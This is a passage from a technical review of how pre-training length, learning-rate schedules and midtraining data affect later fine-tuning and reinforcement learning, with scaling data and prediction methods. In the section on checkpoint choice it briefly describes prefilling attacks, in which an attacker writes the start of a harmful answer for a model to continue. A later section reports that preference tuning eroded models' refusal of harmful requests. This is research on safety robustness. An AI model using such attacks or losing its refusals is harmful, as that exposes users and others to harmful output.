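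| Pre-training tokens | Loss without noise | Damage from noise | Loss with noise | Loss with half as much noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 3.00 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 3.01 |
| 1 trillion | 2.80 | 0.08 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| 2 trillion | 2.65 | 0.16 | 2.81 | 2.69 |
| 4 trillion | 2.55 | 0.32 | 2.87 | 2.63 |
| 8 trillion | 2.50 | 0.64 | 3.14 | 2.66 |

The loss without noise falls in every row. With noise, it falls until 2 trillion tokens and then rises. Halving the noise cuts the damage to a quarter and moves the turning point to 4 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern in their small models, where larger changes to the weights made the turning point come earlier.

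They also prove that this must happen in a very simple network, made of two layers that only multiply and add. As it trains, this network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. When it learns a feature of strength $\sigma_n$, the loss with noise changes by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where $d$ is the width of the network. Learning the feature reduces the error by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to damage, which costs at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.2. A feature of strength 1.0 can then lower the loss by as much as 0.80, but a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.01. Late in training only weak features are left to learn, so further training makes the noisy network worse. A language model is far more complicated, so the proof only shows that the effect is possible without anything unusual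 in the data or the optimiser.

### The cost of a lower learning rate

Fine-tuning the small models had much the same effect as noise. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pre-trained for longer, and higher learning rates caused larger increases.

One remedy is to lower the learning rate, which keeps the weights closer to where they started, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Springer and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how the best learning rate for the task changes as pre-training gets longer. If that rate stays the same, task performance and general ability both eventually get worse. If it falls slowly, task performance can keep improving while general ability declines. If it falls quickly enough, both can improve.

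They tested this on six tasks with a 30-million-parameter model, choosing the learning rate that worked best on each task. With long enough pre-training, perplexity on web text after tuning got worse for four of the tasks, including GSM8K and Python code. Perplexity on the task itself got worse for two, RTE and TREC, a question-sorting task. Only SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, showed neither problem.

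Tuning at a lower learning rate may avoid some of this damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tuned four models with one billion parameters on Anthropic-HH at various learning rates. When the models were compared at the same loss on the training data, those tuned at lower rates had kept more of their general ability, so taking many small steps seems better than taking a few large ones. However, equal training loss doesn't show whether the models would handle new requests equally well.

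### Training length or learning-rate schedule

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pre-training, so a later OLMo-1B checkpoint has trained on more text and reached a lower rate, which seriously confounds comparisons between public checkpoints. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this. In their controlled runs, they lowered the rate to zero for every model, whatever its training length, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

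Rofin and colleagues nevertheless think that the falling learning rate is the main cause. Their argument starts from a simple picture of training. Suppose the loss is a bowl with curvature $h$, and a weight is at distance $x$ from the bottom. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves it to

$$x - \eta h x = (1 - \eta h)\,x$$

If the curvature $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots and lands further from the bottom of the bowl. Training at a rate of 0.01 therefore can't settle in a bowl with a curvature above 200, while training at 0.001 can settle in one with a curvature of up to 2,000. Lowering the rate lets the model settle in sharper regions, where later changes to the weights do more damage. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so this limit may not hold exactly for them.

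SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, help separate the effect of more text from that of a falling learning rate, because their developers held the rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only near the end. Rofin and colleagues added noise to the weights of successive checkpoints and measured how much the models' predictions changed. This sensitivity stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate came down, so more text alone was not enough to increase it. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

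This is good evidence that the learning-rate schedule matters, although it is a correlation in two models. It doesn't by itself explain why Springer and colleagues' longer runs were more sensitive, since the learning rate ended at zero in every run. This may be because the longer runs spent more steps at low rates, and so had more time to move into sharp regions. Training models at a constant rate for different lengths of time, then giving them all the same final decay, would help to separate the effect of training length from that of the decay.

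The size of the training steps can also distort measurements of sensitivity in other ways. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) disturbed ten checkpoints from one run and measured how far their later updates moved apart. This distance had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate, but only 0.64 with a score meant to measure each checkpoint's sensitivity.

If curvature is the problem, developers should be able to reduce it during pre-training. Watts and colleagues, who include Springer and two others from the overtraining study, tried three ways of doing so in models with 20 to 150 million parameters:

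- They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, and then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. This favours flat regions, but it roughly doubles the cost of training.
- They raised the peak learning rate.
- They shortened the final phase in which the learning rate falls.

All three reduced the damage from later fine-tuning, even when they made the base model slightly worse. The base model had its lowest loss when the learning rate fell over the last 20% of training, but the best trade-off between learning and forgetting came from 5%, the shortest phase tested. In one comparison on code, pre-training loss rose by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 without it. SAM kept its advantage when the base models had equal loss, so the benefit is not fully explained by SAM learning more slowly and behaving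 like a shorter run.

The researchers also applied SAM to OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, after ordinary pre-training on 4 trillion. Tuning on mathematics then caused 31% less forgetting than it did after the standard recipe.

These results suggest another possible reason why, in the study of fifty models of the same size, models trained with high learning rates tended to have worse perplexity but perform better after tuning. Those models may have been in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where fine-tuning did less harm, but the study did not measure curvature.

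### How far the effect reaches

Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may not have this problem, or this one may not have trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. The larger model reached only about 430 tokens per parameter and would need 17.5 trillion tokens to match that ratio. Nobody knows whether tokens per parameter is the right measure, but even Llama 3 8B, at 1,875, is below the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

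Size may also help directly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger models withstand random changes to their weights better. A model's performance hardly changes while its weights stay within a certain region around their original values, but collapses outside it. If fine-tuning stays inside that region, a long pre-training run may do no harm.

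Other evidence for a decline is mixed. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also tuned a series of checkpoints on Anthropic-HH. With longer pre-training, loss on that data kept falling, while loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly. When a judge compared answers, models tuned from late checkpoints did about as well as the one tuned from the final checkpoint. This suggests that the last part of pre-training added little to chat ability but did not clearly reduce it.

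*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, across 36 runs, models with lower pre-training loss were, as usual, more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts after supervised fine-tuning. This broad trend does not rule out a decline at the end of very long runs. Together with the steady improvement of 801, a 30-billion-parameter model, the trend suggests that overtraining is an exception, mainly of concern for small models with very long pre-training.

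Even without a steady decline, the last checkpoint may not be the best one to tune. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that how a model generalises can swing back and forth during pre-training, while its loss and benchmark scores improve smoothly. The researchers used small tests to pick one checkpoint that generalised well, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did not, at 4.9 trillion. After the same tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

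After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint also resisted 53% of prefilling attacks, compared with 21% for the later one. In these attacks, an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the final ones, although further training had improved results on the kind of data used for tuning. Some of the GPQA gap could be noise, because the test has only a few hundred questions, but the gap in resistance to attacks is much larger. The researchers chose these two checkpoints because they differed so much, and most neighbouring checkpoints are probably more alike.

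### Early exposure to the target data

Two models can also have equal scores after one round of tuning and respond differently to the next. This matters to anyone who downloads an instruction-tuned model and specialises it further. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied it with models of 135 million and one billion parameters. The smaller models went through three stages:

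1. They pre-trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text. For some models, the researchers mixed in part of the data for the second stage.
2. They trained on a target subject, such as music, until they stopped improving on it.
3. They trained on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry.

After the second stage, models with and without early exposure to music had almost the same loss on music text, but after the chemistry training, models that had seen more music during pre-training had forgotten less of it. The early exposure was small, at most one pass through 30 to 300 million tokens, or 0.3% to 3% of pre-training. Mixing in the target data also improved the trade-off between remembering the old subject and learning the new one in all four combinations of subjects the researchers tried, which included instruction following.

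Those models had seen the music data more times in total, which might have fully explained the result. Feng and colleagues ran another experiment in which every model saw the music data exactly once, divided between the first two stages. Moving more of it into pre-training made the models worse at music right after the second stage, but better at it after the chemistry training. Models retained the most when the data was split between the stages. The researchers suggest that early exposure leads a model to form separate features for the subject, which later training is less likely to overwrite.

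A developer who compared these models before the chemistry training would have seen no reason to prefer one with early exposure, and in the second experiment would have picked the one that later forgot the most. However, all the evidence is based on loss, because models this small score close to chance on many benchmarks. It is unclear how much the difference would change the number of correct answers in a larger model.

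### The last 500 million tokens

The text a model trains on just before tuning can leave a similar hidden difference. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from one source, such as general web text, mathematics or text about safety. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

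The researchers then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the copies scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and general ability. The researchers then trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, on pairs of answers chosen for helpfulness. This made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The table shows how far the refusal rates of the web and safety copies fell, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests.

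| Test | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety copy did not start with a higher refusal rate, so a test before DPO would not have shown the difference. Extra training on mathematics or on a different selection of web text did not give the same protection. Synthetic educational text helped on some tests.

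The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the copy trained on the safety text last, and by 35.9 in the copy trained on it first. The main comparison also held when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a different task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web and safety copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy.

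The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, and classifier scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. Its higher refusal rate therefore doesn't by itself show that it was safer.

The effect shrank as the model's earlier training got longer. With the same 500 million tokens, the safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pre-training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure varied so much between repeated runs that the true advantage there may be zero. A window this short would therefore barely affect a fully trained model. But the effect seems to depend on the window's share of all the training so far, and at 49 billion tokens a window of 0.1% still had a clear effect. Real midtraining stages take up a larger share than that. Olmo 3's was about 1.7% as long as its pre-training, so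 its contents could plausibly matter in the same way, although nobody has tested this at full scale.

### Good solutions near the starting weights

A direct measure of how easily a model will adapt would be more useful than a list of things that affect it. One candidate is solution density, the share of small random changes to a model's weights that improve its performance on a task. If 30 of 1,000 such changes improved a model's score in mathematics, its density for mathematics would be 3%. Fine-tuning should be easier when the density is higher.

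*Neural Thickets* (2026) applied 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a larger share of the changes improved scores on reasoning tasks. A change that helped with one task often hurt another, so a random change can raise the average loss on web text and still improve a particular skill. Helpful changes were common enough that selecting the best ones and combining the answers of the resulting models worked as a form of post-training.

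Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubted the explanation. They left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's score for each possible next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. The gains may therefore come from generating varied answers and selecting or voting among them, so they aren't good evidence that the weights lie near many specialised solutions.

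*A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2025) formalises a similar idea as downstream free energy, a measure of how concentrated good solutions to the new task are near a checkpoint. Computing it requires data from that task, but the researchers show that, under certain conditions, a version computed from pre-training data can be used instead. Their experiments, which they describe as preliminary, support this.

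For a large model, it may be simpler to measure adaptation by fine-tuning the model a little. *No Second Run* describes a model's "learning aptitude" by fitting a curve to its scores as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. The curve separates the score at the first tuned checkpoint from the improvement that follows. Models can then be compared by how much data each needs to reach the same score. One that needs 1 billion tokens learns from the data twice as efficiently as one that needs 2 billion, even if it started lower. The team used this method to compare 801 with other models, and left choosing among the checkpoints of a single run to future work.

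## Whether scores after supervised tuning predict results after reinforcement learning

Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after supervised fine-tuning. A team that has tuned a base model in several ways has to pick one version for this stage, and the obvious choice is the one with the highest score. That choice extends the transfer assumption to a later stage, because it assumes that scores after supervised tuning predict results after reinforcement learning. A wrong choice can waste days of training on a single run.

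### Why supervised tuning usually comes first

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek therefore began training R1 with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, followed by more supervised fine-tuning on both reasoning and other tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning to make the model helpful and harmless.

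Supervised tuning can also raise a model's success rate above zero. Reinforcement learning needs this because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

Some models can benefit from reinforcement learning without supervised tuning first. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it worked about as well as supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning. However, the reported results leave out some runs from the earliest checkpoints that failed to improve. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than supervised tuning until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics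 and reasoning to the pre-training data.

### How a group of answers becomes an update

Most of the studies below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of an answer is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

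$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the first answer.

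If all four answers are wrong, the rewards and their mean are all 0, so every advantage is 0. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the problem, even if one attempt was nearly right. It also learns nothing if all four answers are right.

If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that a group teaches it nothing is

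$$(1-p)^G + p^G$$

With groups of eight attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 85% for a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, 50% at 8.3% and 6% at 30%. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

### When higher tuned scores mislead

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on worked solutions to mathematics problems, varying how many solutions they used, which ones, and how many times they passed through them. They then trained the tuned models with GRPO, using 16 answers per question, and averaged their accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. They repeated the reinforcement learning at least four times for each recipe and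 reported the best result.

In one set of Llama models, the score after supervised tuning explained 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning, a correlation of about 0.66. If the scores are normally distributed, the version that scores higher after supervised tuning would also score higher after reinforcement learning in about 73% of pairs. The supervised score is therefore useful for choosing between versions, but it would pick the wrong one in more than a quarter of pairs.

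Some of the errors followed a pattern in which repeating the same solutions raised the score after supervised tuning for longer than it raised the score after reinforcement learning. Mistral's tuned score kept improving for up to four passes through the data, but its score after reinforcement learning levelled off after two. On MATH-500, Llama scored 5% lower after tuning on varied solutions without repetition than after tuning on repeated ones, but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning. This problem arises in supervised tuning, unlike the catastrophic overtraining that Springer and colleagues found in pre-training.

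A little repetition helped, though. With the same amount of computing, training twice on half the solutions usually gave better results than training once on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Models tuned on the shortest solutions also improved their scores quickly during supervised tuning, but they gained less from reinforcement learning and finished behind models tuned on a random selection. Short solutions are easy to learn because they are close to what the model already writes. They probably give too little practice at the long reasoning that harder problems need.

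Supervised tuning raised Qwen3's scores substantially, but tuning on more solutions did not improve results after reinforcement learning. Repeating the solutions made the final result worse, and some tuned versions scored well below the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The exceptions were tuning on the longest solutions, which helped, and tuning on a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short ones, which gave the best final result. Qwen3 may have already seen a lot of similar reasoning before the experiment, so that most of the tuning only brought out skills that reinforcement learning would have brought out anyway, but Kang and colleagues did not test this.

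### Estimating pass@k

The scores so far are for a single answer (pass@1), but Kang and colleagues found that pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is right, was a better guide to the final result. To estimate pass@k for a problem, the tester samples $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counts the number $c$ that are right. The estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

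Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ answers, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

For example, suppose two of ten answers are right and the tester wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers from ten, and 56 of them use only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. This method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. A simpler method treats 2/10 as the model's true chance of success and computes 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, but its results are too low on average. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem to estimate pass@64.

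An invented example with ten problems shows why a large $k$ can help:

| Model | Chance of solving each problem | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Groups of 16 that teach something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | four always, six never | 40% | 40% | none |
| B | 30% on all ten | 30% | nearly 100% | over 99% |

Model A has the better score, but it can't learn from these problems with GRPO, because its answers to each problem are either all right or all wrong. Model B can learn from all ten and could easily overtake it. Real models are less extreme, but pass@64 shows how many problems a model can sometimes solve, and those are the problems it can learn from with GRPO.

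Experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest that narrow supervised tuning can make a model more like A. When they tuned on one solution per problem and then applied reinforcement learning, the second stage raised pass@1 on GSM8K but lowered pass@32. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both. But supervised tuning on an average of 23 solutions per problem, with no reinforcement learning, gave a higher pass@32 than either of these methods. The harm may therefore come more from a lack of variety in the solutions than from supervised tuning itself.

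### Loss on held-out solutions

Kang and colleagues' other predictor is the loss on worked solutions that they kept out of the tuning data. As they repeated the tuning data, benchmark scores kept improving, but the held-out loss eventually rose sharply. This is a standard sign of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. Versions with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning. If a model gives most of its probability to solutions it has memorised, it will probably generate fewer alternatives, leaving GRPO with fewer correct solutions to reinforce.

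Held-out loss, unlike pass@64, can't fairly compare versions of a model tuned on different selections of solutions. A model tuned on short solutions may predict long ones badly because they differ from its training data, regardless of how well it would do after reinforcement learning.

This table shows how well each measurement ranked the versions by their final scores. The figures are Spearman correlations, which are Pearson correlations calculated on ranks instead of scores.

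| Model | What varied | Versions | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | number of solutions and passes | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | number of solutions and passes | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | selection of solutions | 17 | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | selection of solutions | 12 | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

If we again assume a bell-shaped distribution, choosing the version with the higher pass@1 would be correct for 75% to 79% of pairs, and choosing by pass@64 would be correct for 88% to 94%. Using pass@64 would therefore avoid roughly half or more of the mistakes made with pass@1.

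The researchers also tried to predict the final scores. They fitted a line to half of the versions and tested it on the other half. For Llama versions that differed in the number of solutions and passes, pass@1 explained 57% of the variation, pass@64 explained 87% and held-out loss 88%. For Mistral, the figures were 29%, 57% and 79%, but they changed a lot depending on which versions were in each half.

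Although the project trained hundreds of models, each of these comparisons uses only 10 to 17 versions. They exclude Qwen3 because its versions' final results were too close together, so we don't know whether pass@64 would have predicted the results for Qwen3, where tuned scores were most misleading. Measuring pass@64 also takes a fair amount of compute, since it needs at least 64 answers to every question, but much less than several reinforcement learning runs of up to five days each.

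### A reversed ranking in programming

Pass@64 can also miss large differences. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved a version after different numbers of passes through the data, and gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

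| Passes through the data | Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | Best pass@10 during it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1 | 80.6 |
| 1.9 | 16.3 | 75.0 |
| 2.9 | 15.9 | 67.1 |
| 3.8 | 17.3 | 60.8 |
| 5.8 | 18.7 | 48.1 |

The version with the best score after supervised tuning had the worst result after reinforcement learning in every run. Pass@64 before reinforcement learning was of little use in predicting this, since it was between 89.7% and 93.2% for all five versions. The test had only 40 problems, and the gap in pass@10 was much smaller, 59.7% against 55.3%, when measured more thoroughly at the end of training with 128 answers per problem. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, showed no such reversal. Its four versions all finished with a pass@10 between 84% and 88%.

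Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was more informative for Qwen. It fell from 0.227 to 0.120 as tuning went on, and versions with higher entropy tended to do better (Spearman correlation 0.69). Aphale and Liu argue that low entropy made the answers in each group too similar, which left GRPO without a training signal. The most heavily tuned version's pass@1 was 2% at its lowest. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer and so provide no signal.

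A lack of signal can't be the full explanation, because it should leave a model roughly where it is, and this one had fallen from 18.7% to 2%. The researchers also tuned a version with label smoothing, which raises entropy by training the model to give a little probability to every token. That version started with a pass@1 of 60%, high enough for most groups to contain both right and wrong answers, but its pass@10 during reinforcement learning never exceeded 21.4%, so something else must have damaged it. High entropy is evidently not enough, and raising it artificially could make the result worse.

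### How much supervised tuning is enough

The best amount of supervised tuning varies between studies. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained models to navigate computer screens, one pass through the supervised data gave lower rewards than two to five passes at the start of reinforcement learning, but the highest rewards at the end. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compared 1, 8 and 16 passes for a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning eventually collapsed when it started from the 1-pass or 16-pass checkpoint, even though the 16-pass checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-pass one. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found, in a controlled experiment on combining simple skills, that longer supervised tuning greatly improved the results of reinforcement learning, with no sign of later harm.

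These differences make a fixed rule about the number of passes unreliable. It is safer to save several checkpoints during tuning and compare them.

### Chess models under one recipe

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found a much tighter relationship than Kang and colleagues did, though it used pre-training loss as the predictor. The researchers chose chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. Each model went through three stages:

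1. It pre-trained on human games from the website Lichess, written as sequences of moves.
2. It had supervised tuning on chess puzzles. Each example listed several ways the game might continue and then gave the best one, so the model learned to reason in moves instead of words.
3. It practised puzzles with GRPO and earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

The main analysis covers 36 runs with models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and 8 to 11 amounts of pre-training for each size. All the models had the same supervised tuning. Models with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The Spearman correlation between loss and puzzles solved was −0.93 when the models had done little reinforcement learning and −0.99 when they had done the most.

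The researchers summarise the results in one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R$ is pass@1 after reinforcement learning with compute $C$, $L$ is the pre-training loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens. The first term gives the score at a reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The second gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This gain depended mostly on $T$, so models pre-trained on more tokens also tended to improve faster.

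When the researchers fitted the formula to 35 runs, it predicted the remaining run with a typical error of about one percentage point. The typical error was about five points for the runs of the largest size when they left all of those out of the fit.

The correlation of −0.99 may be slightly overstated, because it uses values from a straight line fitted to each run, and for a run that stopped early the line extends beyond the data. The lines are generally steeper for models with more pre-training, so extending them widens the gaps between models in the expected order. But −0.93 is already a very strong correlation. The researchers found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter language model.

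### Why the two studies differ

The chess study and Kang and colleagues' study are compatible because they compare different things. The chess models ranged from tiny and barely trained to much larger and well trained, but all had the same supervised tuning, so most of the differences between them came from pre-training. Kang and colleagues compared versions of one model at a time. Within each comparison, every version had the same pre-training and therefore the same pre-training loss, so that loss could not distinguish them.

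Pre-training loss can help a developer choose a base model, at least when the candidates were trained on similar data with the same tokenizer, as the chess models were. Relying on it is riskier for public models, and perplexity ranked the fifty versions of a one-billion-parameter model worse than chance. To choose between tuned versions of the same base model, a developer needs a measurement taken after the tuning, such as pass@64.

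The chess study also helps to explain why pass@k is a useful but imperfect predictor. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. Pass@1 rose substantially, while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models. So reinforcement learning mainly made the models better at choosing solutions they could already find, but it also led to some discoveries on hard puzzles that pass@k measured beforehand might miss.

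Tuned scores can still predict final results when many recipes are compared on one model. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, tuned Qwen2.5 7B on various kinds of chess data and then applied reinforcement learning. Versions that scored better after tuning tended to finish with better scores, as did versions whose reasoning mentioned fewer illegal moves or was rated more highly by another model. The main comparisons used the same amount of tuning data, 15 million tokens, so no version could gain an early lead just by training longer. Qwen2.5 also had little chess knowledge at the start, so the datasets probably produced large differences in real skill.

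After reinforcement learning, versions of the models tuned to name only the best move scored about as well as versions tuned on whole sequences of good moves. But those tuned only on the best move often gave a final move that had little to do with their reasoning, while those tuned on sequences gave moves that mostly matched theirs.

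## Forecasting a fine-tuning result before the run

Researchers developed perplexity and benchmark scores for other purposes and only later tested them as predictors of tuned results. Since 2024, several groups have built methods specifically to forecast tuning results. Some of these methods compare base models for a given task, while others compare data sets or training settings for a fixed model.

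### Recognising a good answer

A base model often can't write a decent answer to a request, but it may still be able to tell a good answer from a flawed one. RuDE, the method in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, uses that ability as a predictor. For a base model $\theta$ and a type of task $T$, the score is

$$S(\theta, T) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) > \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

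where $x$ is a request, $y^+$ a good answer and $y^-$ a flawed one. The term in brackets is 1 if the model gives the good answer a higher probability and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of pairs that the model gets right. Guessing would give 50%.

The requests come from four benchmarks that grade answers against a rubric, which is a list of things an answer should or shouldn't do. They are HealthBench (medical advice), PRBench (law and finance), AdvancedIF (complicated instructions) and WritingBench. The researchers made the pairs as follows:

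1. Gemini 3 Pro wrote an answer, and GPT-4.1 checked it against every item in the rubric. If any item failed, Gemini revised the answer, for up to five rounds.
2. Gemini then wrote a second answer of about the same length that broke between one and five chosen items and satisfied all the others. GPT-4.1 checked both conditions.
3. A program discarded the failures and presented the two answers in random order as options A and B.

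In one pair, a hospital pharmacist asks for the dose of the antibiotic gentamicin for an 85-year-old with poor kidney function. Both answers recommend a safer combination of drugs and give the same reduced dose for use if gentamicin is unavoidable. Only the good answer includes a question about whether the pharmacist has checked for local resistance to the drugs. The full set has 28,683 pairs. The researchers checked 100 by hand and agreed with 92%.

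The researchers scored 16 base models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters, then compared the scores with how well each developer's own tuned version did on the original benchmarks. The last column converts correlation to pairwise accuracy in the same way as before.

| Benchmark | Correlation with tuned score | Approximate pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 0.91 | 86% |
| PRBench | 0.80 | 80% |
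| HealthBench | 0.67 | 73% |
| WritingBench | 0.62 | 71% |

The abstract reports a correlation above 90%, but RuDE reached that level only on AdvancedIF. The paper argues against knowledge tests such as MMLU mainly because they correlate weakly with fine-tuned results on HealthBench, where RuDE's own correlation was 0.67. With 16 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.26 to 0.88. Perplexity did slightly better than RuDE on AdvancedIF, with an absolute correlation of 0.93, but had almost no correlation with results on HealthBench (0.04). RuDE's advantage seems to be that it predicted results at least moderately well on all four benchmarks.

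Model size probably explains much of this. The larger model had the higher average RuDE score in 104 of the 118 pairs of models that differed in size. Tuned scores also tend to rise with size, so parameter count might have predicted them nearly as well as RuDE did. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

The tuned versions also came from different companies with different recipes. The researchers see this as a strength, because RuDE worked without information about the recipes. It could also raise the correlation, since a company that is good at pre-training is probably good at post-training too. However, differences between recipes add noise, which would lower it.

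Qwen2.5 7B averaged 41.4% on RuDE and Gemma 3 4B averaged 45.4%, both below the 50% expected by chance. RuDE's formula compares the probabilities of two whole answers, but the experimental settings suggest that the models picked a letter after seeing two solved examples. If the small models sometimes replied with neither A nor B, that would explain the low scores. RuDE would then partly measure skill with lettered options, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found to depend heavily on practice.

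The method also depends on how the flawed answers are made. In one variant, the researchers used the best and worst of 32 ordinary GPT-5 answers, and GPT-5 picked the better one only 27% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-5 must have systematically preferred answers that the rubric marked down. The researchers concluded that this version was too hard, but difficulty alone doesn't explain a score below chance. The result is some evidence against the idea that models able to write good answers can also recognise them.

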